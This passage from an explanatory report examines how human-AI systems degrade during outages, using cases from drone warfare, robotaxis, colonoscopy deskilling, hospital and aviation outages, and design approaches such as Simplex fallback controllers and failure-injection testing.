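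The two estimates have different starting points. Watling and Reynolds' figures imply that 20% to 40% of piloted drones got through. A rise from 30% to 75% would multiply the success rate by two and a half, and a rise from 15% to 75% would multiply it by five. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and crews may use their best drones in the most promising conditions. But even the smaller improvement is large, and the obvious explanation is that a drone that no longer needs the link loses little when the link fails.

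This is the clearest case in which more automation makes a system less vulnerable to degraded conditions, but it is a narrow one. A person has typically already picked the target, and the automation only has to complete the attack. The success rate measures only how often drones hit what they were aimed at, not how often they hit something they should have spared or how often a pilot with a working link would have called off the attack.

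#### The US rule on lost contact

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and communications fail or degrade, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The rule allows a drone that has lost its link to complete an operator's order but not to choose a new target. Suppose an operator has selected a particular armoured vehicle when jamming cuts the link. The drone may continue to that vehicle, but if the vehicle has gone, the drone may not choose another one nearby, however similar it looks.

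The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons of both types must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders intended. If they can't, they must break it off or get further instructions from the operator, so without a link they would have to break it off.

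A target that an operator selected before the drone lost contact may no longer be safe to attack when the drone arrives. Little will have changed after ten seconds, but after twenty minutes the soldiers in a targeted vehicle may have surrendered, or civilians may be standing next to it. The operator's choice becomes less reliable as time passes, and without a link the operator cannot change it.

### Stop, return, continue or decide alone

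A machine that has lost contact with its supervisor can stop, return to its starting point, keep following its last order or make new decisions by itself. Each option is safe in some settings and dangerous in others.

| Response | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robotaxi at the kerb | A robotaxi on tram tracks or in front of an ambulance |
| Return | A camera drone with a clear route and enough battery | A robotaxi in gridlock, or a drone that can no longer tell where it is |
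| Continue the last order | An infusion pump giving a steady dose | An armed drone whose target has changed |
| Decide alone | A robotaxi at a type of junction it handles well | A robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one |

Stopping protects the passengers and people near the car, and Riva thought the stopped car was "better safe than sorry". In San Francisco, though, stopping moved the risk to other people, such as whoever was waiting for the ambulance. An aircraft that has to keep moving to stay in the air can't stop at all.

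The right choice for the same car at the same junction can also depend on how quickly a remote assistant answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing a dark junction without confirmation carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and that a crash does 1,000 units of harm. Crossing unconfirmed then does 0.1 units of harm on average, while waiting does 0.02 units a minute by blocking other traffic. If crossing is safe once an assistant has confirmed it, waiting is better when the answer comes in under five minutes.

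On a normal day, an answer takes perhaps half a minute. Waiting that long does 0.01 units of harm, a tenth as much as crossing alone, so it is worth waiting for confirmation. The 15-minute wait in the queue example does 0.3 units, three times as much as crossing alone. Waymo's old policy could therefore have been right for years but wrong on the evening of 20 December, even if the cars were as good at crossing junctions as before.

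| Situation | Harm from going on alone | Harm per minute of waiting | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark junction | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 minutes |
| Dark junction, ambulance behind | 0.1 | 1 | 6 seconds |
| Dark junction with rubble, crash ten times as likely | 1 | 0.02 | 50 minutes |
| Parked at the kerb | 0.1 | 0 | No limit |

Pulling over first and asking afterwards, as in the last row, is often better than either waiting or crossing. It isn't always possible, because a car may already be hemmed in by the time it sends its question. An armed drone has no comparable safe place to stop, but breaking off the attack will usually be better than choosing a new target, even if the mission fails, because a wrong decision would do such great harm.

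To choose well, the car needs an estimate of how long the answer will take. A company whose network still works could send its cars the current queue length. A car that has lost its link can't receive this, so it can base its estimate only on how long it has already waited.

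## When the AI is unavailable

A robotaxi that loses its link can try to pull over, but a hospital must keep caring for patients when its software goes down. Staff usually notice such an outage quickly and have minutes or hours to respond, unlike drivers who must take over within seconds. The outage may last for days, though, and people have to do the AI's share of the work until it ends.

An outage takes away the tool. People may also have lost the skill to work without it, and the organisation may no longer have the records, staff and procedures that manual work needs. These losses can occur separately. Suppose six radiologists each read eight scans an hour, 48 in total. AI raises each one's rate to 12, so the hospital keeps only four of them and still gets 48 scans read. If the AI then goes down, the four will read 32 scans an hour even if they have lost no skill, and a third of the scans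 will have to wait. Training wouldn't close that gap, because the hospital employs too few radiologists.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor looks. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

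In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

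The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But the study was observational. Its headline figures compare patients examined before and after the centres introduced the software, and patients were not randomised between those periods. Only after the introduction were examinations randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without AI. All four centres adopted AI, so the study had no centre without it to show whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

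The recorded differences don't explain the fall in the detection rate. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for factors such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before, which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%. However, the adjustment can't account for factors that the researchers didn't record.

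Zhou points out several gaps in the study. It did not report how long doctors took to draw the camera back out, which is when they do most of the inspection. A doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas even if their skill has not declined. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without AI. If doctors could choose the software for patients they were worried about, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Each doctor also did too few examinations to show whether most of the 19 got worse or only a few.

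Doctors using the software found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skill may have fallen, with the software making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The 25.3% is close enough to both other figures that the differences could be due to chance, so it isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

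Even if using AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the video when the software was on. Doctors may start to wait for the software's marks, much as participants in the air traffic experiment stopped searching for conflicts when highlighting did it for them. A loss of attention seems more likely than the loss of decades of skill in three months. It would do the same harm on the first day of an outage, but attention might recover within days, while skill would take retraining to restore.

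The study gives little evidence that patients were worse off. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

Specialists disagree about how much the study shows. In a commentary quoted by The ASCO Post, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested that it might also change how doctors interpret earlier trials. Across 44 randomised trials, detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If using AI had lowered the unaided rate in those trials by six points, as it may have in Poland, only two of the eight points of benefit would be real. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without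 AI in each trial had used it before.

A longer study in Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to it, says that detection without AI kept improving over three years, particularly among doctors who were already good. The letter also warns that the software may draw attention to trivial growths, because doctors in the Japanese study found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. That would be a problem while the AI is working, and isn't evidence about what happens when it stops. Like the Polish study, the Japanese one was observational, so neither can establish whether doctors lost skill.

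### What happens just after AI is withdrawn

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing two periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group had to solve three more problems alone. A control group worked alone throughout.

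Participants could skip any problem. They were not penalized for wrong answers, so the researchers treated a skip as giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Right, after using AI | Right, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
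| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared and used those scores instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment also tested people beforehand, and both differences were clear in its results.

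How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later got 65% of the problems right. Those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them may explain the difference.

These experiments show that people who have just lost an AI do worse than people who never had it, but not that anyone lost a skill. The control group had practised on every problem unaided and seen the right solution after each mistake, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from high school mathematics, where practising with GPT-4 worsened students' later unaided work and a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. For an organisation training new staff,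 missed learning is as serious as lost skill. Its veterans may cope with an outage by using skills they built before the AI came. Bainbridge worried that plant operators in the 1980s were relying on skills from before automation in the same way.

Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over years of use. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and a nurse whose software has failed has much stronger reasons to keep trying than someone earning a few dollars to solve fraction problems.

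### Four days without language models

People who lose access to AI at work can, for example, ask a colleague or put the task off, which a three-question test doesn't allow. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to do without them for four working days. The ten people whose results they analysed included students, a junior developer and an English teacher. Participants made at least five diary entries a day, writing when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview afterwards.

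Without the AI, many participants did less work or did it less well. One stopped polishing emails to her professor, another gave up organising information, and a third decided that looking up some equipment wasn't worth the time. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and one had to work overtime. They had also become reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden, although some found colleagues more useful than the AI.

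Some participants doubted that they could do parts of their job alone. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Others saw benefits, such as understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own.

Oh and colleagues argue that these difficulties arise because people have reorganised their work around instant help, not because their skills have declined. If so, people have mostly lost procedures. The diaries can't settle this because nobody measured the quality of the work. The participants were also few, mostly in their twenties, and chosen because they depended heavily on language models.

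The conditions were mild. Participants had agreed to the interruption and knew when it would end, so they could sensibly postpone tasks, but a doctor can't postpone treating a patient with sepsis. Participants also still had email, web search and their colleagues, which may be unavailable in a real outage.

### When hospitals lose their records

Hospitals have had many outages of that broader kind. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to check services at 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759. More than 200 of the interrupted services were directly involved in patient care. Most services came back within six hours. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the hospitals used its software. The scans also recorded only services,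 so they can't show how many people were harmed.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, can last for weeks. Hospitals typically go back to paper charts, postpone planned operations and ask ambulances to take patients elsewhere. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay studied such attacks using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died there, compared with three in 100 normally. The attack can't have changed which of these patients were admitted, because they arrived before anyone knew of it.

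Sending patients to other hospitals shifts part of the burden to those hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments that still had their systems when a cyberattack disabled a nearby group of San Diego hospitals for about a month in 2021. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35% compared with the weeks before, the median wait grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. These departments could still take the extra patients, but if shared software fails at a third of hospitals on the same morning, neighbouring hospitals may be working on paper too.

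None of these studies separates the loss of AI from the loss of everything else, and the two will often happen together. When the record system is down, a sepsis model like COMPOSER receives no data, and the nurse who would have checked its alert can't see the patient's record either. A paper chart helps only if somebody printed or copied the patient's medicines and allergies before the outage.

### The outages of 12 and 13 November 2026

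Two large failures in one week in November 2026 show how many activities can depend on one piece of infrastructure. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither has been linked to AI.

On Thursday 12 November, many customers lost access to Microsoft's office services. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* says the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, although some people had partial access during that time. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made the servers handling email connections stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with this combination.

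When the service lost capacity, it automatically redistributed the traffic. This is a sensible response to one broken server but can make a widespread problem worse. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each is handling 80. If two fail, the other eight must run at full capacity. If one more fails, the remaining seven each receive about 114 requests a second and may fail as well.

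The affected services included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as well as email, Teams and shared files. An office worker who usually asked Copilot to summarise a contract might therefore have been unable to open the contract or ask a colleague about it. The Korean diarists lost only the AI, so an outage like this is probably more disruptive than what they experienced.

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the United States. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the agency's communications network became unstable at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, affecting 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm. Early findings pointed to equipment at two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and the network stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris,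 blocked both sites.

The FAA described about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which overwhelmed ageing equipment. The companies disagree about the cause. The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticized L3Harris for being slow to find and contain the problem.

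Three days before the failure, the FAA had extended SMART, its AI tool for planning air traffic, to the whole country, but Roda reports that officials did not connect the two. Microsoft likewise said that AI agents had played no part in its outage. Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, quotes Senator Mark Warner on a possible indirect connection. Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations feel pressure to fix them all at once, and that old systems can't handle that pace of change. This may be true of other failures, but Microsoft, the FAA and L3Harris have not named a rushed security fix as a cause.

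About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when departures stopped, and hundreds turned back or landed elsewhere, according to Sunny K S (2026), in *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11*. Stopping departures kept more aircraft from joining them while radar and communications were unreliable. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them a direct result of the halt. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, gives nearly 18,000, perhaps over a longer period, and reports that the recovery was slower because ground crews were working with radios and paper. These methods still work when a network fails, but they could not quickly put a whole country's flights back in order.

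### New York, 1991

On 17 September 1991, air traffic controllers in New York lost their telephone lines after a fault in an AT&T building went unnoticed for more than six hours. Horn (2026) reconstructs the failure in *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control*.

At 10:10 am, staff switched the building from mains power to its own generators, as they had agreed to do when the city needed electricity. A voltage spike tripped a badly adjusted safety relay, which cut off the equipment that converted mains power for the telephone lines. Batteries took over immediately and kept every line working, so users had no reason to suspect a problem.

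The batteries were meant to give staff time for repairs, but somebody had to know that repairs were needed. One warning lamp had burned out. A second alarm lacked a metal strap that completed its circuit, and nobody had tested it for 15 months. Its wire carried current only during a fault, so on the control panel a broken alarm looked the same as a healthy power supply. A bell rang, but somebody had clamped it, making it too quiet to hear. Another alarm was visible in the power room, but nobody walked through until the evening shift.

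The batteries ran out at 4:40 pm, during the afternoon rush. Controllers at the regional radar centre and at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark airports simultaneously lost radar, their main radios and the computer links for handing over flights. They guided aircraft on short-range backup radio and passed information by hand from tower to tower, while the FAA halted traffic at the airports. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the failure delayed or cancelled 1,174 flights, affected 85,000 passengers and took more than seven hours to repair fully.

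Even then, the cause was not obvious. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an FAA spokesman at first mistakenly blamed a severed cable in Lower Manhattan. The federal communications regulator later criticised AT&T's management, according to the same newspaper's *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991).

The batteries hid a fault that staff could have repaired in time, until everything suddenly failed, just as Bainbridge's automatic valve hid a growing leak. AI can hide a fault in the same way. If software fills in a failed sensor's readings so well that nobody notices, the repair may start only when a second sensor fails and the estimates fail too.

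The controllers' main and backup lines all ran through the same power room, so the backup lines gave them no protection. The short-range radio did not depend on that room, so controllers could keep talking to aircraft. The FAA told GAO that a new network would prevent such failures. But in 2026, Roda described the agency's backup communications as running on the same network as the main ones.

### Why the person and the AI can fail together

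In a hybrid system, a person can take over if the AI goes down. How much this helps depends on whether the person and the AI rely on the same things to work. Suppose each is unable to work 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that some of these failures come from a network that both of them use. If each is out for a share *q* of the time, and the shared network causes a fraction β of that, both are out at once for roughly

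β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

of the time. The first term is the time when the network is down, and the second is the time when the two happen to fail separately at the same moment. With *q* at 1%, the total grows quickly.

| Share of failures caused by the shared network | Time per year with neither AI nor person |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours |

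If only a tenth of the failures are shared, the human and the AI are both unavailable for 9.5 hours, almost 11 times as long as estimated by assuming independent failures. Network failures account for about 8.8 of those hours. They would occur even with perfect software and tireless staff, so an organisation that spends its whole budget on better models and more training will hardly reduce them.

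People and the AI systems they work with can depend on the same data or infrastructure without anyone noticing. A doctor and a sepsis model both read the same patient record, so their judgments are less independent than they seem. A remote assistant in another country may still depend on the phone mast next to the stalled car. Staff may need the network to log in, find the emergency instructions or even learn that they need to take over.

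Switching to a backup can fail as well. In 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide flights into Newark suddenly could not see, hear or talk to their aircraft. Their backup line did not take over immediately, according to the television station KEYT. During the outage, the controllers still had their skills but could do almost nothing with them.

Past incidents may give a false sense of safety, because shared failures are rare but very large. Of the 1,006 telephone outages that GAO counted in 1990 and 1991, only ten affected half a million customers or more. Those ten accounted for 37.5 million of the 69.3 million customers affected. A hospital that reviews a few years of small faults will mostly see cases where the AI failed and the staff coped, and may conclude that its human backup works.

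An outage rarely leaves people with nothing to work with, which the calculation above does not account for. A doctor without records can still examine the patient and ask about allergies, and a pilot without a controller still has instruments and fuel. People add most in an outage when they have information that doesn't pass through the failed network. A hybrid with a nurse at the bedside may therefore keep working when a fully automated system in a distant data centre has stopped. But a drone that carries its own cameras and software can outlast a hybrid whose operator is cut off by radio jamming.

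## How to build systems that keep working in part

No organisation can prevent every outage, but it can decide in advance what its system will still do during one. A fallback mode is the reduced way a system works when its normal mode is unavailable.

In a hypothetical ambulance control room, a call-taker types notes on each call, and an AI model in a distant data centre uses them to rate how urgent the call is. The model then recommends an ambulance based on the vehicles' live positions, and a dispatcher confirms or changes the choice. If the software fails, the room has to keep working because people will still call. Designers have several ways to keep part of such a service running, and each protects against different failures.

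### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody can prove it safe. The other is simple, and engineers have proved it safe within set limits. A monitor switches control to the simple one when the system gets close to those limits. The two don't have to do the same job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so a car's simple controller might only be able to brake.

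*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a pole that a motor keeps upright. A neural network normally did the balancing. The monitor combined the pole's angles and speeds into an instability index, where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 was the limit beyond which the simple controller could not recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller at 1 and back to the network only at 0.1. Without that gap, an index wavering around 1 would make the controllers swap constantly, which can cause instability. When a push unbalanced the pole, the simple controller steadied it and the network then resumed. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, so it could detect if the program froze.

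This protection depends on knowing which states the system can recover from. Nesti and colleagues had to estimate this set, and they note that their simulations can't guarantee that every state in it is recoverable. Timing was also tight, with the slowest response taking 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car whose driving AI failed to see a stationary obstacle. It compared the AI alone with the AI backed by each of two safety layers that detect obstacles by laser. The older layer braked for any obstacle that seemed too close. The newer one used the AI's lane detection to tell whether the obstacle was in the car's lane, and if it was in the next lane, the layer only eased off the accelerator. Each design had ten runs with each obstacle.

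| Design | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Older safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Newer safety layer | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Both layers prevented every crash, but neither got the car to its destination when an obstacle was in its own lane, partly because the test ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planning software before resorting to the brakes, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

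The newer safety layer uses information from the AI, which makes it less cautious but also means that a fault in the AI can mislead it. In an invented example, a lane-detection fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane-detection fault misleads the newer layer 40% of the time. If both faults happen together, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a crash risk of 55% for the AI alone, 10% with the older layer and 28% with the newer one.

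The experiments assumed that every sensor worked, so they are evidence of protection against an AI's mistakes but provide little evidence about lost data. Keeping a vehicle safe is also a narrower goal than keeping a service going. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such checks protect the vehicle without considering whether it can still complete its mission. When a system has several controllers, designers also have to show that the controllers interact safely, according to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026). For example, ten robotaxis can each stop safely but block a street together.

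The control room could use a similar rule that puts any call about a patient who isn't breathing at the top of the list, whatever the model's rating. Anyone can check that rule by reading it. But there is no equivalent of the instability index for a vaguely described stroke, so a simple rule will catch only some of the model's mistakes.

### Models that run without the network

A local model runs on a computer in the control room or vehicle and takes over when the central model stops responding. The best example so far is the onboard automation of drones in Ukraine, although it performs only a narrow task.

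Local computers are usually less powerful, so the model has to be smaller. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, lists several techniques in its guide to robustness, including distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A variant prepares the small model to work without some types of data that were available in training, which would suit a control room where staff expect to lose the traffic feed. AESIA also advises developers to test on hardware identical to what the system will run on, since limited memory or speed can change how well a model works.

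A local copy of the central model will keep working during a network failure but will repeat the central model's mistakes. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the backup differently. For the control room, that could mean a rule-based program or a model from another developer. A local model also needs electricity and up-to-date local data, and staff need to know when it has taken over, or they will trust the weaker model as much as they trusted the stronger one.

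### Moving work between person and machine

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change, usually in response to signs that the operator is struggling. One published requirement is that automation should help most when workload is highest. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues looked for ratings of workload, fatigue and trust that would predict how well a person would take over from the automation, so that a system could adjust before performance fell. The relationships they found did not hold in their later air traffic study, so nobody yet has a dependable trigger of this kind.

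The importance of a decision can also trigger a handover to a person. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the AI act alone in safe situations and call in a person for critical ones. This is a form of deferral, and a person who took no part in the earlier decisions may need time to catch up.

Shifting work to the AI based only on the operator's workload can do harm. A major accident may overload dispatchers and also produce calls unlike those the AI has learned from, so the system would give the AI more work just as it became less accurate. The system therefore needs to track the AI's condition as well as the operator's.

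| | AI working well | AI degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator coping | Usual division of work | Operator takes on more |
| Operator overloaded | AI takes on more | Fixed rules, extra staff and fewer tasks |

If the operator is overloaded and the AI is degraded, moving work between them doesn't help, so the organisation has to reduce the work or bring in other people. The AI's condition is also hard to track, because it can fail without producing a signal that the system could react to.

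### Tools for checking the automation

A checking tool lets people test one of the automation's answers without redoing the whole task. In a 2024 experiment, Vanessa Bowden and colleagues gave some participants an optional tool for checking whether two simulated aircraft were on course to come too close. The automation normally detected such conflicts, but it failed once. Participants with the tool intervened sooner and raised fewer false alarms than those with only the automation.

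Participants who had both the tool and the automation were still slower than those who had only the tool and faced the same conflict. Both groups turned to the tool at about the same time, so the delay probably came from deciding whether to believe the tool, which showed a conflict, or the automation, which had never been wrong before and showed none. An organisation can shorten that hesitation by deciding in advance what staff should do when two such sources disagree. In the control room, the rule might be to send an ambulance if either the software or the dispatcher's checklist rates the call as urgent. This would send some ambulances unnecessarily, which matters if few are free.

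An optional tool helps only if people think to use it. It also must not depend on the same data as the automation, or both can fail together, as highlighting and conflict resolution could in the layered air traffic aids.

### Practice without the AI

Staff can practise working without the AI at regular, scheduled times instead of waiting for it to fail, either by switching it off for part of a shift or by working through simulated cases. Bainbridge recommended this in 1983, and the case for it rests mostly on what happens when people don't practise. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) reviewed several fields and argue that long reliance on AI leaves workers less able to step in when it fails. They did not measure how much practice would prevent this, and a control room has little basis for choosing an hour a week over a day a month.

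What staff practise may matter as much as how often they practise it. In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen their aid fail in training were more likely to check it later, so some sessions should use an AI that gives wrong answers, and others one that is switched off. Sessions should also vary, unlike the Arizona teams' coordination training, which did not help with broken equipment. Practice on quiet nights won't prepare anyone for losing the software on a busy Saturday, though managers will be tempted to schedule it then because slow manual work does the least harm.

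### The control room loses its systems one by one

Suppose the ambulances' live positions stop reaching the control room. After ten minutes, an ambulance driving at 50 km/h could be more than 8 km from where the map shows it. The software therefore displays the age of each position and stops recommending ambulances once the positions are a minute old. It keeps rating how urgent calls are, because it still has the call-takers' notes. The dispatcher asks crews by radio where they are and chooses which ambulance to send.

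Next, the network fails and the central model can't be reached. A small local model takes over after ten seconds, and a banner on every screen shows the change. Dispatchers now decide how urgent each call is, using a checklist and treating the local model's rating as advice. Crews who lose contact finish their current job and drive to an agreed standby point. This works only if telephones and radios don't depend on the failed network. If they do, the telephone company has to redirect calls to a neighbouring control room.

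Then the power goes out. Batteries run the telephones, radios and lights for two hours, but not the computers. An alarm alerts staff as soon as the batteries take over. In New York in 1991, the staff who could have acted did not find out until the batteries were empty. Dispatchers record each call on a paper card with the same checklist questions and make every dispatch decision themselves. The supervisor decides whether to transfer calls to the neighbouring control room. If the transfer takes half an hour, it has to start within 90 minutes of the power cut.

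| Situation | Who decides how urgent a call is | Who chooses the ambulance | Who starts this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI, unless the dispatcher overrules it | Dispatcher, on the AI's recommendation | – |
| Positions lost | AI, unless the dispatcher overrules it | Dispatcher, by radio | Software |
| Network lost | Dispatcher, with advice from the local model | Dispatcher, by radio | Software |
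| Power lost | Dispatcher, with a paper checklist | Dispatcher, by radio | Supervisor |

Restarting is risky too, because when power returns, the software has no record of the calls recorded on paper and might recommend an ambulance that is already carrying a patient. Staff should enter the cards first, and the supervisor should then authorise the restart. An international standard for industrial robots similarly requires a deliberate restart before a robot that has stopped because of a failure resumes work.

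### Testing the failures

Published requirements can help designers find what they have left out. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA and the US aviation regulator. It classes 49 as decision support, 11 as failure recovery and three as dealing with the limits of decision aids. These counts don't measure quality, and other categories, such as safe modes, also deal with failures. Even so, a designer who gave each requirement equal time would spend far more of it on giving advice than on what happens when the advice is unavailable.

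Mavridou and colleagues say that a plan for failure should specify who stabilises the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. Typically the robot detects the failure, a person chooses the response and both carry it out. This works when the system reports the failure, but for silent failures designers also have to specify who should notice, and how. One of the collected requirements is that warnings of a coming failure should allow for the time people need to adjust. If a dispatcher needs two minutes to locate every crew by radio, a ten-second warning is too short.

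Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, describe a way to look for failures before anyone builds the system:

1. Draw a diagram of the task with separate lanes for the person and the machine.
2. Mark each point where information passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each point.
4. Turn these into failures specific to the system.
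5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The list includes questions about the AI's output, such as whether a small change in the input can reverse the answer, or whether the AI reports how uncertain it is. In an invented air traffic example from Larwood and colleagues, an AI recommends the order in which aircraft should land. Small changes in the data keep altering its recommendation, and the controller can't make sense of it in time. The controller may then follow the recommendation without understanding it, or ignore the AI from then on, even when it is right. Larwood and colleagues did not test the method, so nobody knows what share of real failures it would find.

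Analysis on paper also can't show how people will react. That takes failure injection, which means causing failures on purpose and recording what happens. In a simulator with acted calls, testers could cut the control room's position feed and later freeze it, so that the map still looks live. They could disconnect the network during a rush of calls, or make the AI confidently rate a cardiac arrest as minor. Misleading output like this greatly worsened nurses' performance in the Ohio State study, and a test that only switches the AI off would miss it. Bansal and colleagues produced misleading output by recording an AI's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle ahead.

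The test should measure people and software together, because the local model may work perfectly while nobody notices the banner. Useful measures include how long staff take to notice each failure, how many staff never notice it, and how long it takes to send the right ambulance. Testers should report these figures for each kind of failure as well as the average, because a system that mishandles every call involving a failure can still score 98% if those calls make up 2% of the test.

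Staff also have to be tested on many injected failures before a good result is strong evidence of reliability. If they handle all of 20 injected failures correctly, and the tests are independent, their true rate of mishandling such failures could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a mistake. Few control rooms could run that many tests for every kind of failure, so they would have to concentrate on the most dangerous ones.

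### What the EU AI Act requires

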